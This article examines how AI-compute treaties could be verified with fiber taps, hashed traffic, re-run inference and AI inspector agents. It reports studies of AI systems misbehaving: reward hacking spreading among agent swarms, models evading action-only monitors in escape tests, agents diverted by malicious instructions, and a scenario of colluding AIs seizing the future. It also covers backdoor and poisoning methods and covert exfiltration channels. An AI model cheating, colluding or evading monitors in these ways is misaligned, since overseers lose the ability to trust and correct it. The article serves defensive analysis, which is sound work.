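Both pass a network tap on the way. A splitter, which can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, copies the light to a small device. The device groups the packets and calculates a hash of each group. It can't detect where a request begins or ends, or distinguish a contract from a model file or an engineer's login session. Cankaya wants the device's circuits fixed at the factory, with no software, because that leaves an attacker very little to exploit.

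The hashes leave on another fiber, which splits so that both sides receive them. The prover has its own copy of the traffic, so it can recalculate the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else. The tap could still hide a message in the timing or brightness of its light pulses. To erase any such message, the prover's equipment converts the light into an electrical signal and then sends new pulses on its own schedule. The prover might alter the hashes during this step, so another splitter returns the new signal to the verifier's device for comparison. The tap doesn't send timestamps, because their last digits could carry stolen data, so each side records when a hash arrives.

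The verifier now has a long list of hashes but none of the content. The prover keeps the original traffic, or whatever it needs to reproduce it, and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which request. The prover may lie in the manifest, but it can no longer change the traffic without causing a mismatch with the verifier's hashes.

This partly solves the problem of files that nobody handed over, because the verifier holds a hash of everything that crossed the link, and the prover fails the check if it can't produce the matching data. But it covers only chips behind a tap. The paper doesn't try to find undeclared data centers. When a reader raised this, Cankaya replied that the problem was very important but probably more political than technical.

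Keeping the originals could also take a lot of storage. Cankaya's main example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. At 10 kilobytes per request and reply, that would come to 170 terabytes a day. Other traffic on the same links could multiply the figure, and nobody has published a good measurement of that traffic.

### Three computers that have to agree

Weeks later, the verifier might pick the hashes that cover the contract summary. It sends its choice over a one-way data link to an isolated facility in the prover's data center. Cankaya thinks the facility could be as small as three server racks. The prover supplies the traffic those hashes cover, along with the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the work.

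The facility holds three separate computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different chips, software and suppliers, so that a single flaw doesn't affect them all. Each one does the following:

1. It checks the traffic against the hashes and reassembles the request and the reply.
2. It runs the request through the declared model again and checks that it gets the same reply.
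3. It judges whether the work was allowed.

The computers then compare verdicts. If they agree, a short message leaves the facility and both sides see it. For a lawful request, the message might contain only the hashes the computers checked. For a violation, it might identify the suspicious hashes without revealing the text.

Re-running a large model takes powerful chips, which are also the hardest to trust. Cankaya therefore gives each side a small, simple control computer that sends the work to ordinary AI chips but withholds the reply the prover claims to have sent. A tampered chip could otherwise return that reply without doing any work. The chip has to calculate its own reply, which the control computer then compares with the prover's. In principle, Chinese inspectors could use Nvidia chips in this way without trusting Nvidia.

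A check can fail in three ways. If the prover can't supply data that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If re-running the request gives a different reply, the prover may have lied about the model or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the two sides have to investigate. If the three computers disagree, no verdict leaves the facility, and the disagreement must be investigated.

A dishonest verifier could leak information by causing disagreements on purpose. Cankaya notes that each deliberate fault can leak one bit, and proposes that the two sides agree on a limit to how many faults they will tolerate. The limit would have to be strict, because the choice of which checks fail can carry information too. There are about 4.5 billion ways to place three faults among 3,000 checks, enough to encode 32 bits.

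### Why one prompt can give 80 replies

The scheme depends on getting the same reply to the same prompt twice, which is difficult. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt through the Qwen-3-235B model 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though they had set the model to always choose the most likely next word.

The cause is rounding. A computer that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it worked from left to right, because it would round away each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. AI chips do billions of such additions in parallel, and the order can depend on how many other requests the chips are handling at the time. A tiny difference occasionally changes one word of the output, and then every later word may change.

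A cheater could use this freedom to smuggle out secret data, encoding about six bits in each reply by choosing among 80 acceptable ones. If all 17 billion daily replies in Cankaya's example allowed as much choice, the total would be about 13 gigabytes a day, enough to leak the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in less than two days.

The check in *DiFR* allows small differences between a reply and the verifier's own run. Both sides use the same random starting number, and the verifier measures how far the reply departs from its own result. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* builds a similar system to put an upper limit on how much hidden data a cheater could smuggle out in replies. The better the declared computation predicts each word of a reply, the less hidden data the reply can carry.

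Exact re-running would close the gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced the rounding errors of several types of Nvidia chip in software, without using the same type of chip. To do this, the verifier needs to know the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests each chip was processing at once. Only the number of requests changes while the model is running, so the prover would have to log little more than a single number for each step. The demonstration used a small model, Qwen3 4B, and Cankaya hasn't yet made the software fast.

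One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact re-running would require every piece of software in the data center to behave predictably, that any update could break this, and that companies would move serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that most inference software already gives identical results under identical conditions, and that DeepSeek had made its V4 inference code fully deterministic for its own reasons. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on all the steps before it.

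Cankaya seems to agree that training is harder to verify, and suggests starting with inference and tests of finished models until methods for training are ready. That is awkward for a treaty like MIRI's, which mainly restricts training. The system could still help rule out secret training in pods that a prover has declared for inference, because the trained weights would be of little use until they or their outputs passed through the tap. To check a lawful training run, inspectors would have to draw the monitored boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much faster links inside it.

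### Getting data past the tap

The prover could also bypass the fiber by hiding equipment that sends data by radio, by sound or through the power cables. Cankaya proposes enclosures, filters on the power lines, and jammers that drown out weak signals. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to keep such leaks below about a kilobit per second than to eliminate them.

At one kilobit per second, copying a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights out of the data center would take about four years. But the same channel could carry 125 characters of text every second, or nearly 11 million a day. That would be enough for a secret research project that needed only the model's answers, so enforcing a ban on certain uses would require much tighter bandwidth limits than enforcing a ban on smuggling models out.

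The guarded facility needs even better protection because the verifier's own computer handles the prover's weights and customer data there. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the facility has only three racks, so it is easier to guard than a whole data center.

The verifier could optionally test what a machine has in its memory by filling the memory with random data, then requesting randomly chosen pieces with very little time to answer. A machine that kept a secret model in memory would not have room for all the data and would have to fetch some from elsewhere, which takes longer. Filling a pod's fast memory would take tens of minutes and filling its drives hours, so inspectors could do this only occasionally. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from its neighbor's over a network.

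### What the inspector agent adds

Most of this system doesn't need an AI verifier, because ordinary software can compare hashes, re-run a request and check whether a model is on the approved list. But re-running a request only shows that the computation matches what the prover declared. If a user asked an approved model to help design a pathogen, and the prover recorded this accurately, every hash would still match.

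In Cankaya's proposal, inspector agents decide whether the request was allowed. Internet companies have filtered content automatically for decades, but filters that look for keywords or simple patterns tend to fail when people try to evade them. A language model can instead consider what a request means. Cankaya would also use AI for the harder decision of whether a new model belongs on the approved list.

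Hausenloy and Li built the prototype closest to this role. They gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, software for reading a recorded trace of a chip's telemetry. In their demonstration, Claude judged whether the chip was training or running a model and how large the model was. It also reported its confidence and the signals it had based its verdict on.

Cankaya's description gives no error rates, so it is hard to say whether Claude did better or worse than Rahman and Tajdari's random forest, which uses similar readings and needs far less computing power. Claude's list of signals is an advantage over the forest because a person can check it, for example by looking for a regular dip in power that Claude cites. The stated confidence is useful only if it is accurate, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. Testing this would take many traces whose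 true answer the testers already knew.

The demonstration also covers an easier task than the one in Cankaya's design. Re-running a request already shows whether it was training or inference and which model produced the reply. It is still unclear whether an inspector agent can recognize a forbidden purpose in text written by people who want to hide it, some of whom may add a prompt injection.

Random sampling makes forbidden projects harder to detect, because a project might consist of thousands of requests that each look innocent. Cankaya mentions Clio, a system Anthropic uses to analyze how customers use Claude. Clio can detect coordinated misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Human staff see only summaries, and Anthropic deliberately doesn't let Clio trigger penalties automatically. An inspector that saw one request in a million would probably miss such patterns,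 unless the verifier could use the manifest to ask for related requests.

Putting a language model into the guarded facility also weakens two of the facility's protections. The control computer can hide the expected reply from an untrusted chip, but it can't hide that the prover wants the verdict "allowed", so a tampered chip could return that verdict every time. The verifier might catch this by mixing in requests it knows are forbidden. Using different chips in the three computers also gives less protection if all three run the same inspector, because they share its blind spots. Three different inspectors, however, would often disagree about borderline cases.

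### How many records to check

The verifier can check only a small share of the records. Cankaya argues that this is enough, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time. The argument uses a condition from two cryptographers, Aumann and Lindell. Cheating doesn't pay if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

Suppose a secret project would be worth $10 billion to a state, and exposure would cost it $50 billion in sanctions and lost trade. A 20% chance of detection would be just enough to remove the incentive. But if only a quarter of detections led to any penalty, because the state could blame the rest on faulty equipment, the chance of detection would have to be 80%. A government that expected a decisive military advantage might go ahead even then.

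The chance of detection depends on how many records the verifier samples. If a share f of the records is illicit and the inspector recognizes a share d of the illicit records it sees, each random sample has a probability fd of exposing a violation. The chance that n samples expose at least one is

1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ.

Cankaya's version assumes that the inspector never misses a violation, so d is 1. The table also includes an inspector that misses half of the violations, and gives the number of false alarms if the inspector wrongly flags one lawful record in 1,000. In every row, 0.1% of the records are illicit.

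| Records sampled | Chance of a catch, inspector never misses | Chance of a catch, inspector misses half | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 14% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 1 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 78% | 3 |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 6 |

An inspector that misses half the violations needs twice as many samples, about 6,000 instead of 3,000, to have a 95% chance of catching one. This holds only if its misses are independent. The same condition applies to Scher and Thiergart's classifier, which could miss most violations and still be useful.

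The formula doesn't include the size of the data center, so a very large site needs no more samples than a small one. But what the method can detect depends on a violation's share of the work, and at a large site even a small share can be many requests. In the fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, 0.1% is 17 million requests. If someone made 1,000 requests in a day to plan an attack, the chance that any of them would appear in that day's 3,000 samples would be about one in 5,700. Random checks are therefore good at detecting large-scale secret use of a model but likely to miss rare, dangerous requests.

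### Hiding among the false alarms

Two readers of Cankaya's draft thought false alarms would undermine deterrence. The argument that one slip is enough to expose a cheater assumes that an alarm means cheating. If inspector agents often flag innocent work, a cheater can let itself be flagged, keep its violations about as rare as the false alarms, and wait until the verifier gets used to dismissing alarms.

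This objection appears serious, given the figures in the table. With 3,000 samples, an honest site produces three alarms on average. A site where 0.1% of the records are illicit produces about six, even if the inspector catches every illicit record it samples. If the verifier investigated only after six or more alarms, it would wrongly suspect about 8% of honest sites and overlook about 45% of the cheating ones.

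Larger samples make it easier to tell cheaters from honest sites. With 30,000 samples, honest sites would average 30 alarms and cheaters 60, so a limit of 45 would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of honest sites and miss about 2% of cheaters. But a cheater could cut its violations to 0.01% of the records, which would add only three alarms to the usual 30. Counting alarms can therefore show that cheating isn't common, but the false-positive rate limits how small a violation it can reveal.

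Cankaya proposes investigating the alarms instead of just counting them. The two sides would test the system beforehand to learn what typically causes false alarms. They would also agree on a series of steps, each revealing more than the last, that ends by attributing the alarm to a technical error or to cheating. The paper doesn't specify the steps. The readers doubted that anyone could design them, and one called attribution the least developed part of the proposal.

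Investigators would have better evidence than after an alarm from a power meter, because the hash preserves the exact request that caused the alarm and another inspector can examine the same text. This might make many false alarms easy to clear up. The workload could still be a problem, since Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of items a day, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms per million. Checking a few thousand items a day would be much more manageable, and Cankaya's statistics suggest it would often be enough.

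Cankaya also wants the verifier to be able to recheck old records with newer software. A cheater who gets past today's inspector would still have to worry about any inspector built later, for as long as the prover must keep the records. This probably strengthens deterrence, especially now that language models are improving quickly. But Cankaya acknowledges that penalties have to come in time to matter, and a discovery two years later might be too late. The prover could also destroy the old records and claim an accident. It would fail the check, but that might be less damaging than being exposed.

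Another reader pointed out that deterrence works only on someone who fears the consequences. Cankaya's design addresses two groups of people who might cheat. But an AI model that pursued its own aims through permitted requests would leave records that match their hashes, and the risk of being caught later might not deter it.

### The Glass Perimeter

"Glass Perimeter" is an easier-to-follow version of Cankaya's design, named for the optical fiber that is the only connection between the two sides' electronics. It keeps the same sequence of hashing, random checks and re-running in a guarded room. The verifier's device hashes each complete reply, whereas Cankaya's tap hashes arbitrary slices of traffic because recognizing a whole reply would require a more complicated device.

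The guarded room normally holds two computers, one for each side. A neutral party's computer might be added only after an apparent violation, and a treaty could also let a team of people examine the data in person. Cankaya's steps of investigation might look roughly like this. Compared with having three computers check everything, this arrangement would save money and expose the prover's secrets to fewer machines, but whenever the two sides disagreed, there would at first be no neutral result to compare with their claims.

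The proposal also offers more hope for inspecting training. Methods for training across distant sites might make inspection easier, although they could also help a state hide a forbidden run. Each group of chips works on its own portion of the data, so inspectors could re-run one group's work without taking over the entire data center. This would require training software that gives exactly the same result each time, and the idea is still speculative.

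The Glass Perimeter uses a rule of thumb for sampling. After n random checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. The limit is 1% after 300 clean checks and 0.03% after 10,000. The proposal concludes that cheating would then be almost impossible to hide, which is too optimistic. The rule assumes that the inspector catches every violation, and if it misses half, the limit doubles to 6/n. At a site with 17 billion requests a day, even 0.03% would leave room for about 5 million forbidden requests.

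### What exists and what it might cost

Network taps are an established technology. The German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading data, and about 100 American telecom providers have taps for legal wiretaps. But these owners trust their own equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya wrote with four colleagues, describes a tap for parties that don't trust each other's processors, in which the processors check each other's hashes. The team expects a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

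The tap also needs a filter to remove messages hidden in the timing and addressing of data packets. Researchers at Rice University built one on a programmable network switch. A treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made.

The nearest precedent Cankaya found for the guarded facility is TrustGuard, a small device that repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic before letting any results out. Its developers tested it in simulation and built a prototype whose logic takes 3,543 lines of code, short enough that engineers might be able to prove it correct. Nobody has built the facility, with its rival computers and agreed inspector. Cankaya also lists unanswered practical questions, such as how to supply the equipment with power without opening another route for leaks.

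Zero-knowledge proofs might one day replace the facility, since the verifier's machines would then never handle the prover's data. Researchers have proved one run of a Llama model with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds on one A100 chip, a rate of about 108 proofs a day. By Cankaya's estimate, 100 such chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce enough proofs each day to show that less than 0.028% of requests had used something other than the declared computation. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same assurance. However, current proofs only approximate the chips' arithmetic. They also show which computation ran but not whether its purpose was lawful, and an inspector agent's verdict on that question would need a separate proof.

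Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at about $30,000 each, that means less than $30 million, and ideally less than $3 million. Installation should take weeks or months, using parts that factories can already produce. Nobody will know whether these targets are realistic until someone has built a complete system and attacked it.

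A first test may come from Lucid Computing, whose *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install verification equipment on two servers with 16 GPUs between them, let skilled attackers try to defeat it, and publish which claims hold up. The company says this won't be good enough for a treaty. Nobody knows how to scale this from two servers to 100,000 chips, and the hardest part may be installing that many devices and confirming that each is in the right place.

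In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes this field as tiny and short of money and talent. Specialists at a workshop on treaty verification saw a key difficulty in moving the prover's secret data into the guarded facility without giving either side a chance to tamper with it.

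## Whether a verifier built by one side can be trusted by the other

In Cankaya's guarded facility, each side can bring its own chips, but someone still has to supply the language model that gives the verdict. If an American company trained the model, Chinese officials would wonder whether it would overlook American violations. Testing could not rule this out, because a trainer can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find.

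### What a trainer can hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a program that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the program on applications it held back and finds it accurate. But the firm knows how to change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the program approves it. Under a treaty, the side that built the verifier might alter digits in a training log in the same way, so that the verifier clears a forbidden run.

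They proved two theorems about such backdoors. The first applies to classifiers, however they were trained. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the model. The model answers normally unless the input contains a valid signature, in which case the check overrides its answer.

A tester trying to find the backdoor by trial and error would have to forge a signature, which takes about 2¹²⁸ (3 × 10³⁸) guesses at a common level of security. Trying a billion inputs a second for a century would cover only about 3 × 10¹⁸. Collecting examples of doctored inputs wouldn't help either, because each signature works for only one input.

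This theorem shows that people who can only submit inputs and read the answers cannot detect the backdoor. Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide, but still couldn't work out which inputs would trigger the backdoor.

The second theorem covers testers who can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and plants a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers the program starts from. No efficient test can tell the result from an honestly trained model. However, the proof is for networks with a single hidden layer whose first set of weights keeps its random starting values. A language model has many layers, and training changes nearly all of its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such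 a backdoor would survive ordinary training.

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that a backdoor can stay hidden even from people who hold the weights if the trainer obfuscates the network. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but its workings are unreadable. They also extended the method to language models. Two governments could refuse to accept obfuscated models, but a treaty would still need evidence that an ordinary model has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues advise anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party to assume that it might contain a backdoor.

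### Whether the theorems survived 2026

The two theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues assume that certain mathematical problems take too long to solve in practice. AI systems overturned some well-known assumptions of this kind in late 2026.

The first theorem needs one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. They can exist only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. That question was still unsettled on December 3, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

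In October, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, which is fewer but still grows faster than any fixed power of n. The algorithm gives nothing new for NP problems in general, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The first theorem therefore still stands, though its assumption remains unproven.

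The second backdoor theorem depends on the difficulty of finding a point close to the origin in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, discovered by one of its models, that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the algorithm exploits an algebraic structure that engineers add to make encryption more efficient. The theorem uses lattices without that structure.

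CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who saw the results early, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices. Other findings in the same collection strengthen the case for these systems. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) also describes the unstructured problems as "apparently still standing". Neither assessment mentions backdoors, but together they suggest that the second theorem is intact.

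The October result has also had some effect on lattices. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote under Smart's direction, uses it to derive a faster attack. The attack would help only on astronomically large problems, and it is still far too slow to contradict the theorem.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a version of the hidden-from-everyone backdoor for a more common type of neural network, but it relies on a slightly less secure assumption. The assumption is that nobody can quickly find a planted clique, which is a group of points in a random network that are all linked to one another. The October refutation removed one reason to think that clique problems in general are hard, though it didn't show that they are easy.

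A different discovery, announced on December 5, may matter more for treaties. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but didn't name the algorithms. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) quotes one cryptographer's guess that they include 256-bit elliptic curves, which many signatures use. A trainer could still base a backdoor on a different signature scheme, since the theorem requires only one that works. But if the guess is right, someone might be able to forge the certificates that show a verifier which program a sealed processor is running.

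### Poisoned training text

An outsider can also plant a backdoor by adding documents to the text a model learns from. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents were enough, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no better protected. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the finding may not apply to a subtler one, such as a backdoor that makes a verifier clear a forbidden training run.

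A state could try to poison a rival's verifier if the rival trains it on public web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably leave statistical traces. Inspectors would need the training data to look for these traces, but companies that release a model's weights usually keep the data to themselves.

### Models that repeat their government's line

A model can also be biased without anyone intending it. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared DeepSeek's models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). On a set of politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek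 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

In a later evaluation, NIST compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 Thinking and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, on a "CCP alignment score". In both comparisons, an agency of the US government measured how closely models matched the official views of China, its rival. Chinese officials could fairly ask how the American models would score on a test of American official views.

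It is unclear how much this slant matters for verification. An inspector agent would answer questions about training logs, and a model that repeats propaganda about Taiwan might still count FLOP correctly. The slant is more likely to matter in borderline judgments, such as whether a project counts as medical research or covert weapons work.

More worryingly for verification, CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from their task. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Newer models have replaced all of these, but China could still choose a Chinese inspector because it wouldn't favor the United States, and then find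 that an American prover could manipulate it more easily.

The two sides could test for slant by taking, say, 2,000 sets of records, making two versions of each that differ only in the names of countries and companies, and counting how often the verdict changes. If it changed in 40 cases and 32 of those changes favored the same country, the chance of a split at least that lopsided by luck would be less than 1 in 5,000. Given the DeepSeek result, they should run the test in both languages. The test wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because the records wouldn't contain the signal that triggers it.

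### How well-behaved an inspector has to be

A language model, unlike a random forest, could have aims of its own, and could therefore give a verdict that contradicts what it concluded from the records. Training might have given it an unintended goal, such as protecting other AI systems, or taught it to give whatever answer its examiners seem to want.

Because the inspector works in a sealed room, keeps no memory between sessions and can give only four answers, it can do little damage except by answering wrongly. It therefore doesn't need to be trustworthy in every situation. The parties mainly need its answers to depend only on the records, which is a narrower requirement than for a general assistant with internet access. However, a single wrong answer could hide a forbidden project or start a diplomatic crisis.

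One way to check for misreporting is to read the model's written reasoning. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute drawing on 25 expert interviews, examined how such oversight might weaken. In December 2026, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that oversight was already weakening in some of these ways. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. According to the institute, no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

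This would hurt a treaty in two ways. The parties would learn less from reading the inspector's reasoning. The inspector would also learn less from the prover's records, because Cankaya's design depends on developers keeping their models' reasoning readable.

### Inspectors that fail together

Using several inspectors seems like a natural safeguard. If three inspectors each miss 10% of violations and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one violation in a thousand.

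The inspectors' mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. Suppose half of each inspector's misses come from a weakness that all three share, perhaps because they were trained on much of the same text. Then all three would miss the same 5% or so of violations, about fifty times as many as if their mistakes were independent. A cheater would look for violations that exploit the shared weakness.

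AI inspectors may be more likely to cheat if they can see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated on a task when alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting the teammate's cheating did little to stop other agents from cheating.

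These agents were taking shortcuts on their own tasks, and none was judging compliance with a treaty. But an inspector with millions of records to read could also take a shortcut, by marking records as lawful without examining them. If one inspector did that and the others could see its verdicts, the habit might spread. Vaid's results are a good reason to make each inspector submit its verdict before it sees the others', although this would not fix weaknesses the inspectors already share.

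### An older model as the judge

Rival states may find it easier to agree on an old model as a verifier than a new one. Both states could have studied it for years, and it would probably be less able to deceive its testers. But it would have to judge records from newer systems that are better at programming than it is.

A weak judge can check a stronger system's work when the work comes in the right form. OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a fairly simple program check every step, even though that program could never have found the proof. Without such a proof, checking is slower. The cryptographers in CIRG first saw Anthropic's lattice papers on November 16 and published their assessment two weeks later, after using AI models to help estimate the resources the attack would require.

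An older model could handle some treaty questions well, such as whether the declared number of chips matches the logs or whether a run's history has gaps. It would have much more trouble recognizing a new training algorithm in a million lines of code written by a stronger system, especially if that system had tried to make the code look ordinary. The treaty could put the burden on the developer by permitting only code that the agreed judge can follow. This rule would slow down honest developers, and it would resemble MIRI's draft, which limits intermediate-size runs to techniques on an approved list.

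### Ways to share a verifier

The simplest arrangement is an open-weight model that both sides can test as much as they like. Testing should expose ordinary mistakes and bias, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor, and a prover with its own copy can practice deceiving the model before the inspection.

The two sides could check the model's origin by training it again. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would take about 210 H100s for 100 days, which a government could easily afford. But rounding differences would make it hard to get exactly the same weights, and an exact copy would also reproduce the effects of any poisoned text in the training data.

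Both sides could examine a jointly trained model's training text beforehand, but they would struggle to examine all of it. 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each, hidden among 15 trillion tokens, would make up one part in 60 million. The random starting numbers would be easier to protect. Each side could choose a number, publish its hash, and reveal the number only after both hashes were public. Training would then start from the two numbers combined, which nobody could predict if at least one side had chosen honestly. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this kind of protocol as a defense, and it would also be an easy precaution for Rahman and Tajdari's random forest.

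Further training by the suspicious side might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it, although a network that never changed would look suspicious. They also analyzed a defense that adds random noise to the input and averages the answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and a trainer who knows the amount of noise can plan for it. If the input is computer code, even a little noise could change its meaning.

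The parties could also use narrow tools, such as hash comparisons, FLOP counters and small classifiers, instead of a shared language model. Both sides can examine these tools much more thoroughly, but the tools can't judge what a program or request is for. As a compromise, a language model could write the checking program, experts from both countries could read it, and only the program would run on the secret records. The experts would then have to trust the code instead of the model that wrote it. The program could still miss kinds of cheating that nobody had thought of.

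If none of this satisfies both governments, each could bring its own model. Neither would have to trust the other's, but they would need a rule for combining the two models' verdicts.

### Who gets a veto

Suppose each model detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of lawful records, and the models' errors are independent. If an alarm requires both models to flag a record, the detection rate is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%. If a flag from either model is enough, the detection rate rises to 99%, but the false-positive rate nearly doubles to 1.99%.

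A rigged model changes these results a great deal. Each cell in the table lists the detection rate, then the false-positive rate. The last rule adds a model from a neutral third party.

| Rule for raising an alarm | All models honest | Prover's model always clears | Verifier's model always accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree | 81%, 0.01% | 0%, 0% | 90%, 1% |
| Either is enough | 99%, 1.99% | 90%, 1% | 100%, 100% |
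| Two of three must agree | 97%, 0.03% | 81%, 0.01% | 99%, 1.99% |

If both sides' models must agree before a violation is reported, the prover can use its model to block any finding. Testing with a few records of known violations would easily expose a model that always cleared the prover, but not a backdoored model that did so only when a record contained a secret signal. Letting either model raise an alarm on its own would prevent the prover from blocking findings, but it would also let the verifier accuse the prover at will.

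The two-of-three rule works even with one rigged model of either kind, so it looks like the best of these. Its weakness is the third model, because few countries could build one good enough, and a neutral country that adapted an American or Chinese open-weight model might inherit that model's backdoors. If the third model shared blind spots with the prover's model, the two could outvote the verifier's model even when it was right.

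In Cankaya's design, any disagreement among the three computers leads to an investigation instead of a majority vote. This prevents any one model from deciding the outcome unnoticed, but it leads to more investigations. With the error rates above, three honest models would disagree on about 3% of lawful records, or about 89 in a sample of 3,000. Each model's false-positive rate would have to be 0.1% to reduce that to about nine.

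### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building compliance into the systems that a treaty regulates. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless they required it to violate a particular treaty. The treaty might forbid these agents from attacking critical infrastructure, supporting a coup or carrying out uncontrollably rapid AI research. The proposal builds on the way AI companies already train models to follow a written constitution or specification.

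The paper argues that this could reduce the need for intrusive monitoring of what states tell their agents to do. The state that deployed an agent would be responsible for its actions, and the agent would not become a legal person. The agent would interpret the treaty either by the ordinary rules of international law or by special rules the parties had agreed on. The paper covers only agents deployed by states, not private companies, and says the scheme depends on solving technical, legal and political problems.

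A verifier can check an agent's identity more easily than it can read everything the agent does. If both sides were confident that a certain model refused forbidden research, inspectors could use hashes and re-runs to confirm that a data center ran only that model, without needing an inspector agent to judge the purpose of each request.

That confidence would be hard to reach. A government could train an agent that obeyed the treaty in every test but ignored it when an instruction contained a secret signal. Deciding whether to refuse or comply is a kind of classification, so the first backdoor theorem seems to apply. The government could also divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking tasks, or give the agent false information about the purpose of its work. And it could run a second model, not trained to follow the treaty, on undeclared chips. Verification that used treaty-following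 agents would therefore still need most of the physical checks on chips and data centers, and each model update would require a new round of tests.

### The treaty AI in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a much more ambitious jointly built system. In one of its two endings, the United States and China are close to war, and each has an AI far more capable than any person. The AIs offer to design a common successor, Consensus-1, whose highest priority will be to keep the peace. Both countries replace their chips with tamper-evident ones that can run only the new system, so neither has to rely on the other's goodwill.

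In the story, the hardware works as promised, but both AIs that design Consensus-1 have goals their makers didn't intend. They use the treaty to divide the future between themselves, and Consensus-1 eventually kills nearly everyone. The scenario is fiction and gives no evidence about how likely this is, but it describes a failure that none of the voting rules above would prevent. Each government treats its own AI's approval as a check on the other side's AI, which works only if at least one of the two AIs is loyal to the people it represents.

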